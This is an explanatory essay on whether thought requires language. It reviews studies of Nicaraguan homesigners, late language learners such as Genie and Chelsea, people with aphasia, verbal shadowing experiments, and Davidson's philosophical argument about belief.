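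The researchers gave the same task to four hearing Nicaraguan women who had not been to school and to two deaf users of American Sign Language. Both groups did well when they had time to count. When the experimenter showed each card for only a second or two, so that everyone had to estimate, the homesigners gave the correct number for about 31 per cent of the larger sets and the hearing women for about 34 per cent. The homesigners could estimate about as well as the hearing women, but they gained much less from extra time.

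Another task tested whether the homesigners understood that a set has an exact number. The experimenter put between three and 20 objects in a box and held up that many fingers. When she then stirred the objects, left them alone, or took one out and put it back, the homesigners gave the original number on 97 per cent of trials. When she removed one or doubled them, they never gave it, and they nearly always changed their answer in the right direction. They seem to have known that the box held an exact number of objects, and that stirring would not change it, without having a reliable way to find that number.

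The homesigners also had trouble on tasks that didn't require a number gesture. The experimenter laid out some poker chips and asked them to lay out the same number, or knocked on their fist and asked them to knock as many times on hers. In some trials, they had to lay out one chip for each knock.

| Matching chips and knocks | Homesigners | Hearing women without schooling | Deaf users of ASL |
|---|---|---|---|
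| One to three | 93% correct | 100% | 100% |
| More than three | 33% correct | 91% | 94% |

The homesigners did best when the experimenter's chips stayed in view, but even then they were exactly right on only 61 per cent of the larger sets. They matched her chips to their fingers and used their fingers to decide how many to lay out, instead of putting one of their own chips beside each of hers. When they were wrong, they were off by one or two. None of them used their fingers to keep track of knocks, when it would have helped most. With two of the men, the researchers replaced the knocks with toe taps to leave their hands free, but neither man used his hands or became more accurate.

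Misunderstood instructions are an unlikely explanation, because the experimenter knew no sign language and explained the tasks to the deaf ASL users with the same improvised gestures. Lack of schooling is also an unlikely explanation, since the hearing women had no schooling either and could count.

It is less clear which part of language the homesigners needed. Spaepen and colleagues suggest that the homesigners may have lacked a stable symbol for a whole set, since it is easy to take eight raised fingers as eight separate things. They may also not have realised that each number is followed by another exactly one larger, or that two sets are equal in number if their members pair off exactly. A list of counting words would help with all of this, but so might written numerals or a tally. Massieu's notched stick suggests that someone can keep an exact count without a conventional language,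 though his siblings shared his signs and he may have seen others use notches.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that living among people who count is not enough to make someone good at exact large numbers. It is weaker evidence that handling those numbers requires other parts of language, such as grammar. The results for small sets fit the infant research, since babies who have never counted can also track about three objects exactly. But handling small numbers may also depend partly on language, because *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* reports that deaf children who were exposed to their first language late did worse even with small sets.

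### What another person sees and what a photograph shows

Gagne and Coppola tested whether homesigners could think about other people's minds. All four could identify which of two back-to-back pictures the experimenter was looking at, so the next test was harder. The experimenter put a toy truck or a mug on a turntable and gave the participant four photographs of it from different sides. The participant had to choose the photograph that matched the experimenter's view.

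The homesigners, the first-cohort signers and the hearing Spanish speakers did not differ significantly, and on average each group did better than chance. But each person's score came from only four trials, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference between groups. One homesigner and one Spanish speaker did badly, mostly because they chose their own view. Some of the Spanish speakers reasoned aloud, saying for example that they could see the driver's side and so the experimenter must see the passenger's, but this did not improve their scores.

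The false-photograph test required participants to ignore what was in front of them. The experimenter photographed a toy duck on a chair with an instant camera and laid the print face down while it developed. She then replaced the duck with a truck and asked what the photograph would show. Everyone in all three groups answered that it would show the duck.

Hearing children usually begin to pass this photograph test at about the same age as false-belief tasks. Both tests involve a representation that no longer matches the world, a photograph in one and a belief in the other. Gagne and Coppola therefore had reason to expect that adults who passed one would pass the other.

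### The fake cookies

Most false-belief tasks tell a story in words or pictures. Homesigners can't follow the words and have little experience with picture stories, so Gagne and Coppola used a method that the psychologist Jennie Pyers had developed in Nicaragua. Participants first make a mistake themselves and then predict whether somebody else will make it.

The experimenter put out plates of one, two and four cookies and asked the homesigners by gesture which was best. They all chose the plate of four. When she encouraged them to try one of those cookies, they found that all four were ceramic fakes. She put the cookie back and asked again, and they chose the plate of two because it had the largest number of real cookies.

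A member of the research team who had stayed out of sight then came in. Before this newcomer chose a plate, the participant had to mark a picture to predict the choice. The right answer was the plate of four, because the newcomer could not know that those cookies were fake. A participant who marked the plate of two was predicting that the newcomer would act on something only the participant and the experimenter knew.

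The newcomer chose the plate of four and pretended to discover the trick. Each participant then predicted the newcomer's next choice, and all of them correctly marked the plate of two.

The second test used a matchbox that contained a key. Participants first matched the box with something to light, such as a candle, then opened it and found the key. They then predicted whether the newcomer would match the box with the thing to light or with a lock. Each correct prediction earned five córdobas, and a participant who got everything right would receive about $2.75, a good sum by local standards.

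| Number who passed | Homesigners | First-cohort signers | Spanish speakers with little schooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which picture the experimenter sees | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| False photograph | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 7 of 7 |
| Fake cookies | 0 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 8 |
| Key in the matchbox | 0 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 8 |

The homesigners always predicted that the newcomer would do what made sense given the truth. Nobody marked the plate with one cookie or matched the matchbox with a sheet of paper, so they were not guessing. Poor memory cannot explain their answers either, because if they had forgotten that the four cookies were fake, they would have marked the plate with those cookies and passed.

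The participants might have misunderstood what the experimenter wanted. If they thought they should mark the best plate, they would have marked the two real cookies. To prevent this, Gagne and Coppola began with stickers. Sometimes one sticker was obviously the best, but other times the choice was a matter of taste, and the participant had to consider what the newcomer would like. This makes a misunderstanding less likely, though a few stickers may not have been enough to rule it out.

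Gagne and Coppola mention another possibility, that deaf people may expect hearing people to know more than they themselves do. Homesigners are used to finding that everyone else has already heard the news, so they might have assumed that the newcomer had heard about the cookies. The experimenter indicated that the newcomer had not seen the game, but someone could still have told the newcomer about it. Repeating the test with a deaf newcomer would help settle this.

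### What can four failures establish?

Seven of the 18 participants passed the cookie test. If the three groups did not really differ, there would be about an 11 per cent chance that all four homesigners would be among those who failed. Only four people passed the matchbox test, so for that test the chance would be about 33 per cent. The results fit the idea that language helps people understand false beliefs, but alone they are not strong evidence for it.

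The effect of schooling is hard to separate from that of language. The first-cohort signers had far more schooling than the Spanish speakers, but half of each group passed the cookie test. Schooling is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for passing. It could still help, and the homesigners lacked both schooling and a conventional language. Gagne and Coppola did not test hearing adults with a normal education, so their study doesn't show how hard the test is for people who have both.

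Begby considers the Spanish speakers' results a reason to reject the experiment, because these ordinary adults with jobs did worse than one would expect of a typical five-year-old. He argues that their lack of schooling cannot explain this, since most five-year-olds have not been to school either. Gagne and Coppola suggest that these adults spend most of their time with people they know well, who supply missing information for them. They also cite research in which children from societies without writing did not always pass. Begby replies that such findings only make the tests look less reliable.

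He is right that people who fail this test may still understand that others can be mistaken. Half the Spanish speakers failed the cookie test, and it is hard to believe that they had never realised a friend was wrong about something. School may also help people on the test by getting them used to answering odd questions from strangers, and someone without that practice could understand people just as well.

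Begby also argues that the homesigners' everyday behaviour contradicts the test result, because people who check whether a listener has understood, and try again if not, seem to know that the listener's mind differs from their own. But a homesigner could do this by responding to a puzzled face, without predicting how someone with a false belief would act. Gagne and Coppola suggest a similar distinction, which everyday life would rarely reveal. The homesigners may understand that someone who has seen a thing knows about it, but not always that someone who has not seen it does not know.

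A larger study only partly supports the language explanation. *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not* (Gagne, Goico and colleagues, 2018) reports tests of 35 deaf people aged 6 to 22 in an isolated Peruvian city. Their language experience ranged from none to 16 years. All but one passed the false-photograph test, and that person had not understood the task.

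Only seven of the 35 participants passed a fake-cookie test, and 11 passed a matchbox test. Participants who were older and had more years of language were more likely to pass the cookie test, but experience with language did not predict who passed the matchbox test. In Nicaragua, by contrast, more people passed the cookie test than the matchbox test. The two tests may therefore not measure quite the same ability.

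### Learning signs for "think" and "know"

The first cohort of Nicaraguan signers had few signs for mental states, and the second cohort, who learned to sign from them, developed more. Pyers and the linguist Ann Senghas compared signers from both cohorts in *Language promotes false-belief understanding* (2009) and followed them for two years.

In the main task, according to Scientific American, the signers looked at pictures of two boys who put a toy under a bed. One boy left the room and the other moved the toy. To complete the story, the signers had to work out where the first boy would look. The older signers, who used few signs for mental states, such as "think" and "know", generally failed despite about 25 years of social experience. The younger ones did better. Over the two years, the signers whose language developed also improved at understanding false beliefs.

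Pyers and Senghas concluded that learning language drives this understanding. Their best evidence is that the same people improved over time, which differences in upbringing cannot explain. But someone who learns a sign for "think" has probably also been having more conversations about what people think, and those conversations might matter more than the sign.

Gagne and Coppola's results are hard to reconcile with this improvement. Five of their six first-cohort signers had taken the cookie and matchbox tests with Pyers about ten years earlier, and they did no better the second time. Differences between the tests may explain the conflict. According to Gagne and Coppola, the earlier gains did not extend to every kind of false-belief task, so the signers may have become better at picture stories but not at predicting what a real person would do.

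The two results would also be compatible if improvement depends on learning new signs rather than on the passing of time. The five signers might not have improved because they learned few further signs for mental states during those ten years. Five people are too few to tell which explanation is right.

Begby also mentions a conflicting study of other Nicaraguan signers, in which those who passed and those who failed did not differ significantly in how they referred to beliefs, wishes and decisions. The best predictor of success was the age at which they first encountered sign language. Vocabulary and early exposure could both matter, but the link between them would then be more complicated than the 2009 study suggests.

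Researchers have proposed several ways language might help people reason about false beliefs. It supplies words for mental states, and it lets people put one claim inside another, as in "Tom believes that the shop is open", which can be true when the shop is shut. Ordinary conversation also reveals what other people think. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* describes research on deaf children with delayed language in which both vocabulary and an understanding of such sentences predicted success on false-belief tests. The tests used as few words as possible, so trouble following the questions was probably not the only reason the children had difficulty. Children who know more words also tend to have had more conversation, so these findings do not separate the possible causes.

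### Finding a hidden object

Language may also affect how people remember places. Psychologist Anna Shusterman, who worked with Pyers and Senghas, explained in Wesleyan University's *Shusterman’s Study Featured in National Academy of Sciences Publication* that Senghas had noticed that older Nicaraguan signers had trouble communicating consistently about left and right. The team therefore tested whether these signers also had trouble finding things.

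Medical Xpress' *Language Helps People Solve Spatial Problems* (2010) reported the results of spatial tests with signers. In one task, a signer stood in a small room with one red wall and watched someone hide an object in a corner. The researchers blindfolded the signer, turned them round until they lost their sense of direction, and let them search. To find the object, the signer had to remember both that it was near the red wall and whether it was to the left or the right. In another task, the researchers hid an object in a small model of the room and rotated the model while the signer was blindfolded.

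The younger signers, whose language was more complex, did better at both tasks. Across both groups, people who signed about left and right more consistently were better at searching the room, while those who more consistently mentioned the landmark used to locate something did better with the rotated model. These specific links make it less likely that the younger signers did better simply because they were about ten years younger.

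The results could mean that learning spatial language changes how people think about space. Or the signers may have used language during the task, for example by silently reminding themselves while blindfolded that the object was "left of red". The older signers would then have lacked a useful memory aid, but might have perceived and understood the room just as well. The homesigners' success at imagining rotated objects also suggests that spatial thinking does not depend on a conventional language in general, though the right words may make some tasks easier.

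### Why would babies pass when adults fail?

Onishi and Baillargeon concluded from their experiment that 15-month-olds understood an actor's false belief. If so, it is puzzling that the homesigners, adults with decades of social experience, could not predict that a newcomer would choose fake cookies.

The simplest explanation is that the babies did not understand the mistake, which is plausible given the mixed results of later experiments. If so, the homesigners would have had no early ability to lose or fail to use.

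If the infant results are right, the two kinds of test may measure different things. The fast, automatic process that some researchers think infants have might guide where people look, while answering questions and making deliberate predictions might depend on language. The homesigners had to mark a picture, so they could have failed even if the fast process was working normally.

Findings from deaf infants pose one difficulty for this explanation. Gagne and Coppola cite research by Marek Meristo and colleagues in which deaf children, in one case at about 17 months old, had trouble even with tests that measured only where they looked. If the fast process did not depend on language, deaf and hearing infants should do equally well at that age. Hearing infants may benefit from the speech around them before they can say much, so their success would not show what a child could do without any access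 to language.

The homesigners may also have found it harder than the infants to ignore what they knew, because they had to choose an answer while thinking of the truth. But they all passed the false-photograph test, which also required them to ignore what they knew, so their difficulty seems to have been more specific to predicting what another person would do. That difficulty is no reason to doubt that they have experiences, except perhaps on a higher-order theory that requires a sophisticated understanding of minds.

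Gagne and Coppola suggest testing homesigners by tracking their eyes. Researchers might first use the ManyBabies films, which worked with hearing adults, to find out whether homesigners distinguish knowledge from ignorance. They could then track the homesigners' eyes during the cookie test to see whether they look at the plate of four before marking the plate of two.

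## How much does thought change when language is learned late or lost?

The four Nicaraguan homesigners had never learned a conventional language. Other people learn their first language years late, and some lose theirs in middle age. Comparing these groups can help show whether people need language to use an ability or only to acquire it.

### Three views of what language does

In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) argue that people think without using words or grammar, and use language to tell each other what they think. They accept that language has transformed human culture by letting people learn what others have found out.

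On the developmental view, learning a language helps to build some abilities, which may later work without it. A child may need the words "one, two, three" to grasp exact numbers, but may still be able to calculate if they lose those words fifty years later.

The constitutive view, the most demanding, treats language as part of some thoughts, so nobody could have those thoughts without it at any age. De Villiers has argued for about twenty years that this is true of thoughts about false beliefs. On her account, to think that Tom believes the shop is open, a person has to represent one claim inside another, and only language makes that possible.

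| View of a given ability | Adult who never had a language | Adult who had a language and lost it |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Has the ability | Keeps it |
| Developmental | Lacks it or is poor at it | Keeps it |
| Constitutive | Lacks it | Loses it |

Someone could hold different views about different abilities, such as the developmental view of exact numbers and the communication view of finding one's way home. Many claims are also weaker than those in the table, because language might make a kind of thinking faster or more reliable without being necessary for it. On any of these views, people without language will know less, because they miss what others learn by being told.

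### The critical period

According to the critical-period hypothesis, people can fully learn a first language only if they start early enough. The linguist Eric Lenneberg made the idea famous in 1967 and argued that the period ends around puberty. Many researchers now think the ability declines gradually from early childhood, more for grammar than for vocabulary.

The psychologist Rachel Mayberry tested this without relying on neglected children. In 1993 she reported on 36 deaf adults who used ASL. Twenty-seven had been deaf from birth and started learning ASL, their first language, at ages from infancy to late childhood. The other nine had grown up hearing and speaking English, lost their hearing in late childhood, and then learned ASL. Mayberry asked them all to repeat long, complicated ASL sentences.

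Among the people deaf from birth, those who had started ASL later did worse. But the nine who already knew English did better than people who had started ASL at the same age with no earlier language. Learning any language early seems to prepare people to learn another later, even if the first is spoken and the second is signed.

*Delayed first language exposure negatively impacts object tracking*, by Quam, Carrigan and colleagues, also describes a 2011 brain-imaging study by Mayberry and colleagues. When deaf adults watched ASL sentences, those who had learned their first language later had less activity in language regions towards the front of the brain and more in visual regions at the back. They may have been putting more effort into making out the signs and less into working out what the sentences meant.

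Mayberry's findings are good evidence that a late start has lasting effects on language, but they aren't evidence that late learners think differently. Someone can have trouble with a long sentence and still reason well about what it describes.

### Genie

Genie could hear normally. Her father confined her to a bedroom from the age of about 20 months, often strapped her to a chair, and beat her if she made a noise. She was 13 when the authorities found her in 1970, and she understood only a few words. Over the next few years she learned hundreds more, but her grammar remained very limited. Susan Curtiss, a linguist who worked closely with her, took this as support for a critical period for learning language.

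Genie's thinking was often more advanced than her speech. She did very well on some visual tests, such as recognising faces in incomplete pictures. She also described things that had happened before she could talk about them. "Father hit arm. Big wood. Genie cry," she said of one beating. Like Ildefonso, she had apparently remembered events without words and described them later.

Because of the abuse, the case is poor evidence about what caused her difficulties with grammar. Doctors also disagreed about whether she had been born with an intellectual disability.

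### Chelsea

Chelsea, also a pseudonym, had a much happier childhood. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) reports that she was born with a severe to profound hearing loss, which nobody treated. She lived in the countryside with supportive parents and six siblings, did housework and looked after the younger children. She sat, crawled and walked at the usual ages, and her brain scans as an adult were normal. Her family communicated with her by pointing, gesture and mime, but researchers who visited and studied home videos found no system of homesigns.

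At 32, Chelsea received hearing aids, heard speech for the first time and began lessons in spoken and signed English. She learned many words and kept learning more. Her gestures and facial expressions in conversation were normal, but her sentences were often jumbled, as in "The frogs are the boy holding."

Because Chelsea had not suffered abuse, her case is much better evidence than Genie's that people can learn words as adults but need to start early to learn grammar. But it is only one case, and hearing aids would not have made every sound clear to her. Poor hearing might explain why she missed word endings, but it is less likely to explain why she put words in the wrong order.

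Her reasoning was uneven. Between the ages of 32 and 41, she scored in the average range or higher at copying patterns with blocks, doing jigsaw puzzles and spotting what was missing from a picture, but she did badly at arranging pictures to tell a story. She also took Raven's matrices, a wordless test in which a person chooses one of six pieces to complete a design. She was always right when she only had to continue a visual pattern, but was right just 20 per cent of the time when she had to work out how the shapes were related, little better than guessing.

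Baldo and colleagues argue that a lack of schooling would have lowered all of Chelsea's scores, so her trouble with reasoning probably came at least partly from her limited language. But schooling might matter more for some tests than for others, since children get a lot of practice with picture stories and abstract rules at school, while someone can become good at jigsaw puzzles at home. Her parents did well on both reasoning tests with only six and nine years of school, but that is far more than none. John Grinstead and colleagues reported in 1997 that Chelsea had learned arithmetic despite her poor grammar, so she was capable of some abstract thought.

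### Joseph

Oliver Sacks described an 11-year-old boy called Joseph in *Seeing Voices* (1989). Joseph had just started at a school for deaf children and had no language. He had been deaf from birth, but nobody noticed until he was three, and people had attributed his failure to talk to intellectual disability or autism.

Joseph liked drawing, understood cartoons and soon became cunning at noughts and crosses. But Sacks could not find out how Joseph had spent the weekend, because he did not seem to understand what a question was. Sacks concluded that Joseph had no clear sense of the past, could not plan or consider possibilities, and seemed "stuck in the present".

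This conclusion goes too far. Joseph became cunning at noughts and crosses, so he must have considered where his opponent might move next. Sacks could not find out about Joseph's weekend, which shows that Joseph could not describe his past, but Joseph may still have remembered it. If Sacks had met Ildefonso before Ildefonso's lessons, he could not have learned about the border patrol from him either.

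Chelsea and Joseph had families who cared for them, so abuse cannot explain their difficulties with language. But both had also missed years of conversation, so their cases cannot show whether the lack of words or the lack of conversation mattered more.

### The effects of late language on children

Deafness itself does not seem to cause these difficulties. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* reviews studies in which deaf children who learned ASL from birth did about as well as hearing children on tests of planning, self-control and understanding other minds. Researchers can therefore compare them with deaf children who learned language late.

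The same paper reports an experiment from the University of Connecticut and other institutions with 153 children aged three to seven and a wooden toy called Mr Elephant. An experimenter dropped balls, which she called peanuts, into the top of the elephant's head, and either all of them or all but one rolled out of its trunk. If the child thought a peanut was stuck, they helped Mr Elephant sneeze. The researchers analysed two trials, one in which two balls went in and two came out, and one in which three went in and two came out.

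The researchers expected late language to make no difference, because babies and many animals can keep track of up to three objects. But 59 of the 84 children who had been learning a language from birth got both trials right (70 per cent), compared with 31 of the 69 who had started later (45 per cent). A child who guessed would get both right a quarter of the time. Whether children used English or ASL made no significant difference. The early starters came from better-off families on average, but the gap between early and late starters remained when the researchers took this into account.

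The late starters may still have been able to keep track of three objects. They had to follow instructions and answer in a language they had been learning for only a few years, and remember the balls while these were out of sight, without being told that the number of balls mattered. In a separate test, the experimenter asked children to put a certain number of toy fish in a bowl. Quam and colleagues report that 37 children succeeded with every number up to six but still failed with the elephant. Those children knew the difference between two and three, so the elephant game must also have measured something else, such as attention or memory.

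Santos, Brownell and colleagues found a similar weakness in deaf preschoolers whose hearing parents did not sign (*Language experience matters for the emergence of early numerical concepts*, 2023). These children were worse than hearing children at telling which of two quantities was larger, although babies can distinguish quantities if the difference is big enough. Early language might speed up an ability that does not depend on it, perhaps because adults who can talk to a child also draw the child's attention to how many things there are. The homesigners were nearly always right with up to three objects, which suggests any such delay need not be permanent.

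### What survives severe aphasia

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, usually in the left hemisphere. Some people with aphasia only have trouble finding words. In global aphasia, the most severe kind, people can hardly speak or understand language.

Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, studied three men in their late fifties who had lost nearly all their grammar. When the men heard "The lion killed the man", they could only guess whether the matching picture showed a lion killing a man or a man killing a lion. None could put together a new sentence.

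Arithmetic also has a kind of grammar. The order of the numbers can matter, since 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 have different answers, and brackets put one calculation inside another, as one sentence can contain another. If calculating relies on the grammar of language, the three men should have been unable to do either kind of problem.

The men could handle both the order of numbers in subtraction and the use of brackets. On a set of 40 subtractions, half of which had the larger number second, they got 40, 35 and 37 right. They solved between 43 and 52 of 64 bracket problems, and none of them made more than four errors from ignoring the brackets and working left to right, which gives 24 instead of 6 for 36 ÷ (3 × 2). When asked to keep finding larger numbers below three, one man wrote 2.9, 2.99, 2.995 and so on.

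These results are strong evidence that an adult can calculate without grammar. The men probably did not need number words either, because two of them had trouble with number words but worked well with written digits. However, they still understood many single words, and one had been a university professor with advanced training in mathematics. They also used digits, which are learned symbols, so they had not gone back to thinking about number as a baby does.

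The review *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders* supports part of this conclusion. It finds that people with a form of dementia that gradually erodes their knowledge of what words mean often keep their understanding of numbers much better, though this varies a good deal from person to person.

Some people with severe aphasia can also understand that others hold false beliefs. Baldo and colleagues mention a patient with severely impaired grammar who could work out that someone was mistaken, and even that one person was mistaken about what another believed. This is hard to explain if such thoughts consist partly of sentences.

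### Do some patients reason less well?

Baldo and colleagues think studies like Varley's have tested the wrong patients. People who have lost their grammar may still understand words and talk to themselves silently. People with Wernicke's aphasia often speak fluently but make little sense and have trouble understanding others, so their silent speech may be disordered too.

The team gave 81 stroke patients a card-sorting test. Patients had to work out from the words "correct" and "incorrect" whether to sort the cards by colour, shape or number, and then notice when the rule changed. The 46 patients with aphasia completed an average of 2.6 of the six rounds, and the other patients 4.4. None of the seven patients with the most severe comprehension problems completed more than one round. The patient who understood false beliefs had done badly on this test in the earlier study, so the two abilities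 may depend on language in different ways.

Another explanation is that the strokes had damaged more than language. Fedorenko and colleagues point out that the language areas lie close to areas for other kinds of thinking, so a large stroke can easily affect both. In a related study, Baldo and colleagues compared 37 patients with aphasia and 23 without, and found that the damaged area was about four times as large on average in those with aphasia. They adjusted for this statistically, but the size of the damage does not show which nearby areas it reached.

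The same study provides weaker evidence of a specific problem with reasoning than Baldo and colleagues suggest. The patients with aphasia were significantly worse at arranging pictures into a story, but not at finding the missing part of a picture, which requires less reasoning. However, their average score on the missing-part test was also lower, at 49 per cent compared with 69 per cent. By the standards for their age, slightly more of them were impaired on that test than on the story test.

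Baldo and colleagues claim that language supports reasoning, not that reasoning is impossible without it. They quote Jill Bolte Taylor, a neuroanatomist who lost much of her language in a stroke and later recovered enough to write about it. She remembered a "dramatic silence" inside her head and could not think things through as she had before, but she could still think in pictures. Her account comes from memory, like those of Keller and Ballard, but she had known what it was like to think with language before her stroke. She describes a change in her thinking, not a time when she experienced nothing.

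### What brain scans add

To find a person's language areas, researchers compare brain activity when the person reads sentences and when they read strings of made-up words. The areas that respond more to sentences are mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, and they respond to speech, writing and signing. Researchers can then test whether the same areas are active when that person does other tasks. They locate the areas in each person separately because language areas are next to areas used for other difficult tasks, and averaging many people's brains together can make the two seem to overlap.

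According to Fedorenko and colleagues, the language areas show little activity in brain scans when people do arithmetic, solve logic problems, read computer code or think about what someone else believes. A separate network responds to many kinds of difficult problem, and another responds to thinking about minds. These results fit the findings from aphasia, and because they come from healthy people, hidden brain damage is not a concern.

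At least one task, interpreting pictures of events, is a partial exception. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports that the language areas respond during this task, but that two men with global aphasia could still understand such pictures. They appear to be two of the three men from the arithmetic study. Their success shows that an area can be active during a task without being necessary for it. People may silently describe a picture to themselves even when they do not need to.

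Adams (2020), in *Global aphasia and the language of thought*, argues that aphasia supports the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory that people think in a "language of thought", an inner code that is structured like sentences but is not any spoken language. Findings from aphasia are good evidence that people do not have to think in English. They are weaker evidence for Fodor's code, because the patients might be using mental images or some other form of representation.

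### Thinking while repeating someone else's words

The best evidence for the constitutive view comes from experiments that temporarily occupy healthy adults' ability to use language. In verbal shadowing, people do a task while repeating a recording aloud as they hear it. If they can't do the task while shadowing but can otherwise, the task may require language.

De Villiers tested whether adults could learn a rule nobody had told them while they were repeating speech. On each trial they saw two pictures, one of a dog bumping a car and one of a car bumping a dog. The picture of the dog bumping the car always began to move, though the dogs and cars kept changing. People who were not repeating speech began to look at the right picture in advance after three or four trials, but those who were repeating speech had not learned the rule after 30. They could still learn to distinguish natural objects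 from manufactured ones, or one family of faces from another, but they failed when the rule involved "not". In another study, de Villiers and a colleague found that people who were repeating speech could not predict the right ending to a false-belief story told without words.

These results are hard to reconcile with those from aphasia, since patients with almost no grammar can understand pictured events and false beliefs. Healthy adults may usually solve such tasks by describing them silently, and struggle when they suddenly cannot, whereas the patients have had years to find another way. Repeating speech also takes up attention and memory. To account for this, researchers often compare it with tapping a rhythm, which interferes less, but tapping may be easier.

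Baldo and colleagues also cite a 2011 experiment in which people judged others' beliefs less accurately while repeating speech, but still did better than chance. Overall, the evidence suggests that adults often use language to think about events and beliefs but can do so without it.

### Did the patients need language earlier?

The main objection to the evidence from aphasia is that all these patients grew up with a language. The magazine The Psychologist pointed out in its report on the three men that they might have needed language to learn arithmetic. Varley and colleagues acknowledge this, suggesting that number words may be important when children learn about numbers and that grammar might help them learn mathematics. The men's preserved arithmetic is therefore evidence against the constitutive view, on which they should have lost the ability, but not against the developmental view.

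Fedorenko and colleagues have two replies. One is that young children's language areas are already separate from the areas for other kinds of thinking. But the evidence comes from children of about four, who have been hearing language for years. They acknowledge that nobody knows what these areas do before a child learns language, or how they change between six months and three years, because children of that age rarely lie still in a scanner.

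Fedorenko and colleagues also reply that people who grow up with little or no language can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and work out what causes what. This is good evidence against the claim that all complex thought requires language. It is weaker evidence about whether particular abilities do, because many of these people learned mathematics only after they had started to learn a language. Fedorenko and colleagues accept that language deprivation harms many aspects of cognition and delays some kinds of reasoning, but they think this is expected when people miss such an important source of information.

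Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, reply that separate brain areas do not show that thought developed independently of language. As people become expert at language, the brain may come to handle sounds and grammar in specialised areas, even if learning words has already changed how they think about other things. In experiments the paper cites, for example, adults learned a new category more easily if it had a name. People with aphasia can also find it hard to attend to a single feature, such as the colour that cherries and bricks share.

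Lupyan and colleagues' most persuasive example is false belief. Adults who lose their language usually still understand other people's beliefs, while people who grow up without enough language often have difficulty. They suggest that children need language to learn about other minds in the first place, mainly because people say what they think. The developmental view predicts this difference, although the evidence from people without any language comes from very few cases.

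They also point out that AI systems trained mainly to predict text have learned to do much else, such as diagnose patients. This shows how much a learner can get from language, but a child also learns by seeing and handling things, and may gain some of the same abilities that way.

*Language and Thought* (2025) takes a middle position, that language may not be strictly necessary for any kind of thought researchers have tested but can make some inferences much easier. In *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, Watumull goes further than Lupyan and colleagues and argues that language creates thoughts. He bases this on linguistic theory and the philosophy of art, not on new evidence about people who lack language.

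Part of the disagreement comes from treating language as a single thing. Children and chimpanzees can solve some puzzles about relations only after they learn a word or token for "same". The token gives them something to attach the idea to, even though it has no grammar and is not a language. Similarly, a person can write "9" without knowing the word "nine", so exact numbers may require learned symbols but not a whole language.

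### Telling the time

Dates, like exact numbers, are a convention that people have to learn, as Ildefonso did. To say how long ago something happened, a person also has to count days or years.

Remembering last week and expecting tomorrow are different abilities from knowing the date. The evidence about them in people without language comes mostly from accounts of individuals such as Ildefonso and Genie. Chelsea's difficulty with picture stories may not reflect a problem with time, because she had to work out what the people in the pictures were doing as well as the order of events.

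In the table, "language" means a conventional spoken, signed or written language.

| Capacity | Main evidence | Does it need language? |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Adults without language show fear, frustration and interest, and some later describe what they felt. Taylor remembered her time with little language. | Nothing in these cases suggests that it does. |
| Keeping track of objects | Babies remember hidden objects, and Chelsea did well at visual puzzles. | No. |
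| Small numbers, up to three | Babies and homesigners can track them. Deaf children who learned language late did worse in the elephant game. | Probably not, though early language may help. |
| Exact large numbers | Homesigners are usually close but not exact. Men with severe aphasia can calculate with digits. | People probably need learned symbols, but not grammar once they can calculate. |
| False belief | Homesigners failed two tests, as did many hearing adults with little schooling. Some people with severe aphasia pass. | Language probably helps people acquire it, but adults can manage without grammar. |
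| Calendar time | Ildefonso knew the seasons but had to learn about dates. There is little experimental evidence. | People need to learn a shared system of dates, though perhaps not a full language. |

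## Does consciousness require language?

Nothing in the lives of languageless adults suggests that they lack experience. Some philosophers and psychologists have nevertheless argued that experience, belief or a sense of self requires language. They start from what they think a belief or a feeling must involve and conclude that a baby, or Ildefonso before his lessons, could not have had one. Even if such an argument succeeds for belief, it may not apply to pain.

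### Davidson on belief

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982) that only beings with a language have beliefs. He thought the same of desires, hopes, fears and other attitudes towards a claim, which philosophers call propositional attitudes. According to Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, Davidson held that a being has such attitudes if and only if it can speak a language and interpret other speakers. Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, reconstructs his main argument:

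1. A being with any propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. A being with beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A being with the concept of belief has a language.
4. So a being with any propositional attitudes has a language.

Davidson held that a being must have the concept of belief to have beliefs. This may seem too demanding, since a dog appears to believe that its dinner is coming without having any ideas about beliefs. Davidson defended the requirement with the example of a man who thinks he has a coin in his pocket and finds the pocket empty. The man is surprised because he realises that he believed something false. Davidson thought that a being who could never realise that it had believed something false would have no beliefs. He also thought that people get the idea of being right or wrong by communicating with someone else about things they both perceive. He called this triangulation,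 after the surveyor's method of fixing a point from two positions.

Roskies replies that the argument fails however one understands "the concept of belief". If it means what false-belief tasks measure, children of two and three, who usually fail those tasks, would have no beliefs. That is hard to accept, because they say things like "I think the ball is under the bed". But if Onishi and Baillargeon were right about 15-month-olds, babies have the concept before they have a language. Davidson could still reply that children may acquire the concept with their first sentences and fail the tasks for other reasons, and that the infant results may be wrong.

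The concept might also be the simpler idea that things may not be as one takes them to be. Roskies argues that babies have this idea because they can be surprised. She cites Karen Wynn's 1992 experiment, in which five-month-olds saw two toys go behind a screen, one after the other, and looked longer when the screen came down to reveal only one. But babies can find a scene odd without realising that they were wrong about anything.

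The homesigners who took the fake-cookie test are a better example. They changed plates once they discovered the trick, so they seem to have understood that they had taken fakes for real cookies. Davidson could reply that homesign is enough of a language, since its users interpret one another. His argument would then exclude only infants and animals.

Roskies also doubts that triangulation requires speech. Two people carrying a table through a doorway can learn without speaking that they are dealing with the same object. And a child who compares its view with someone else's must already take that person to be part of the outside world, so the idea of an outside world can't come from the comparison.

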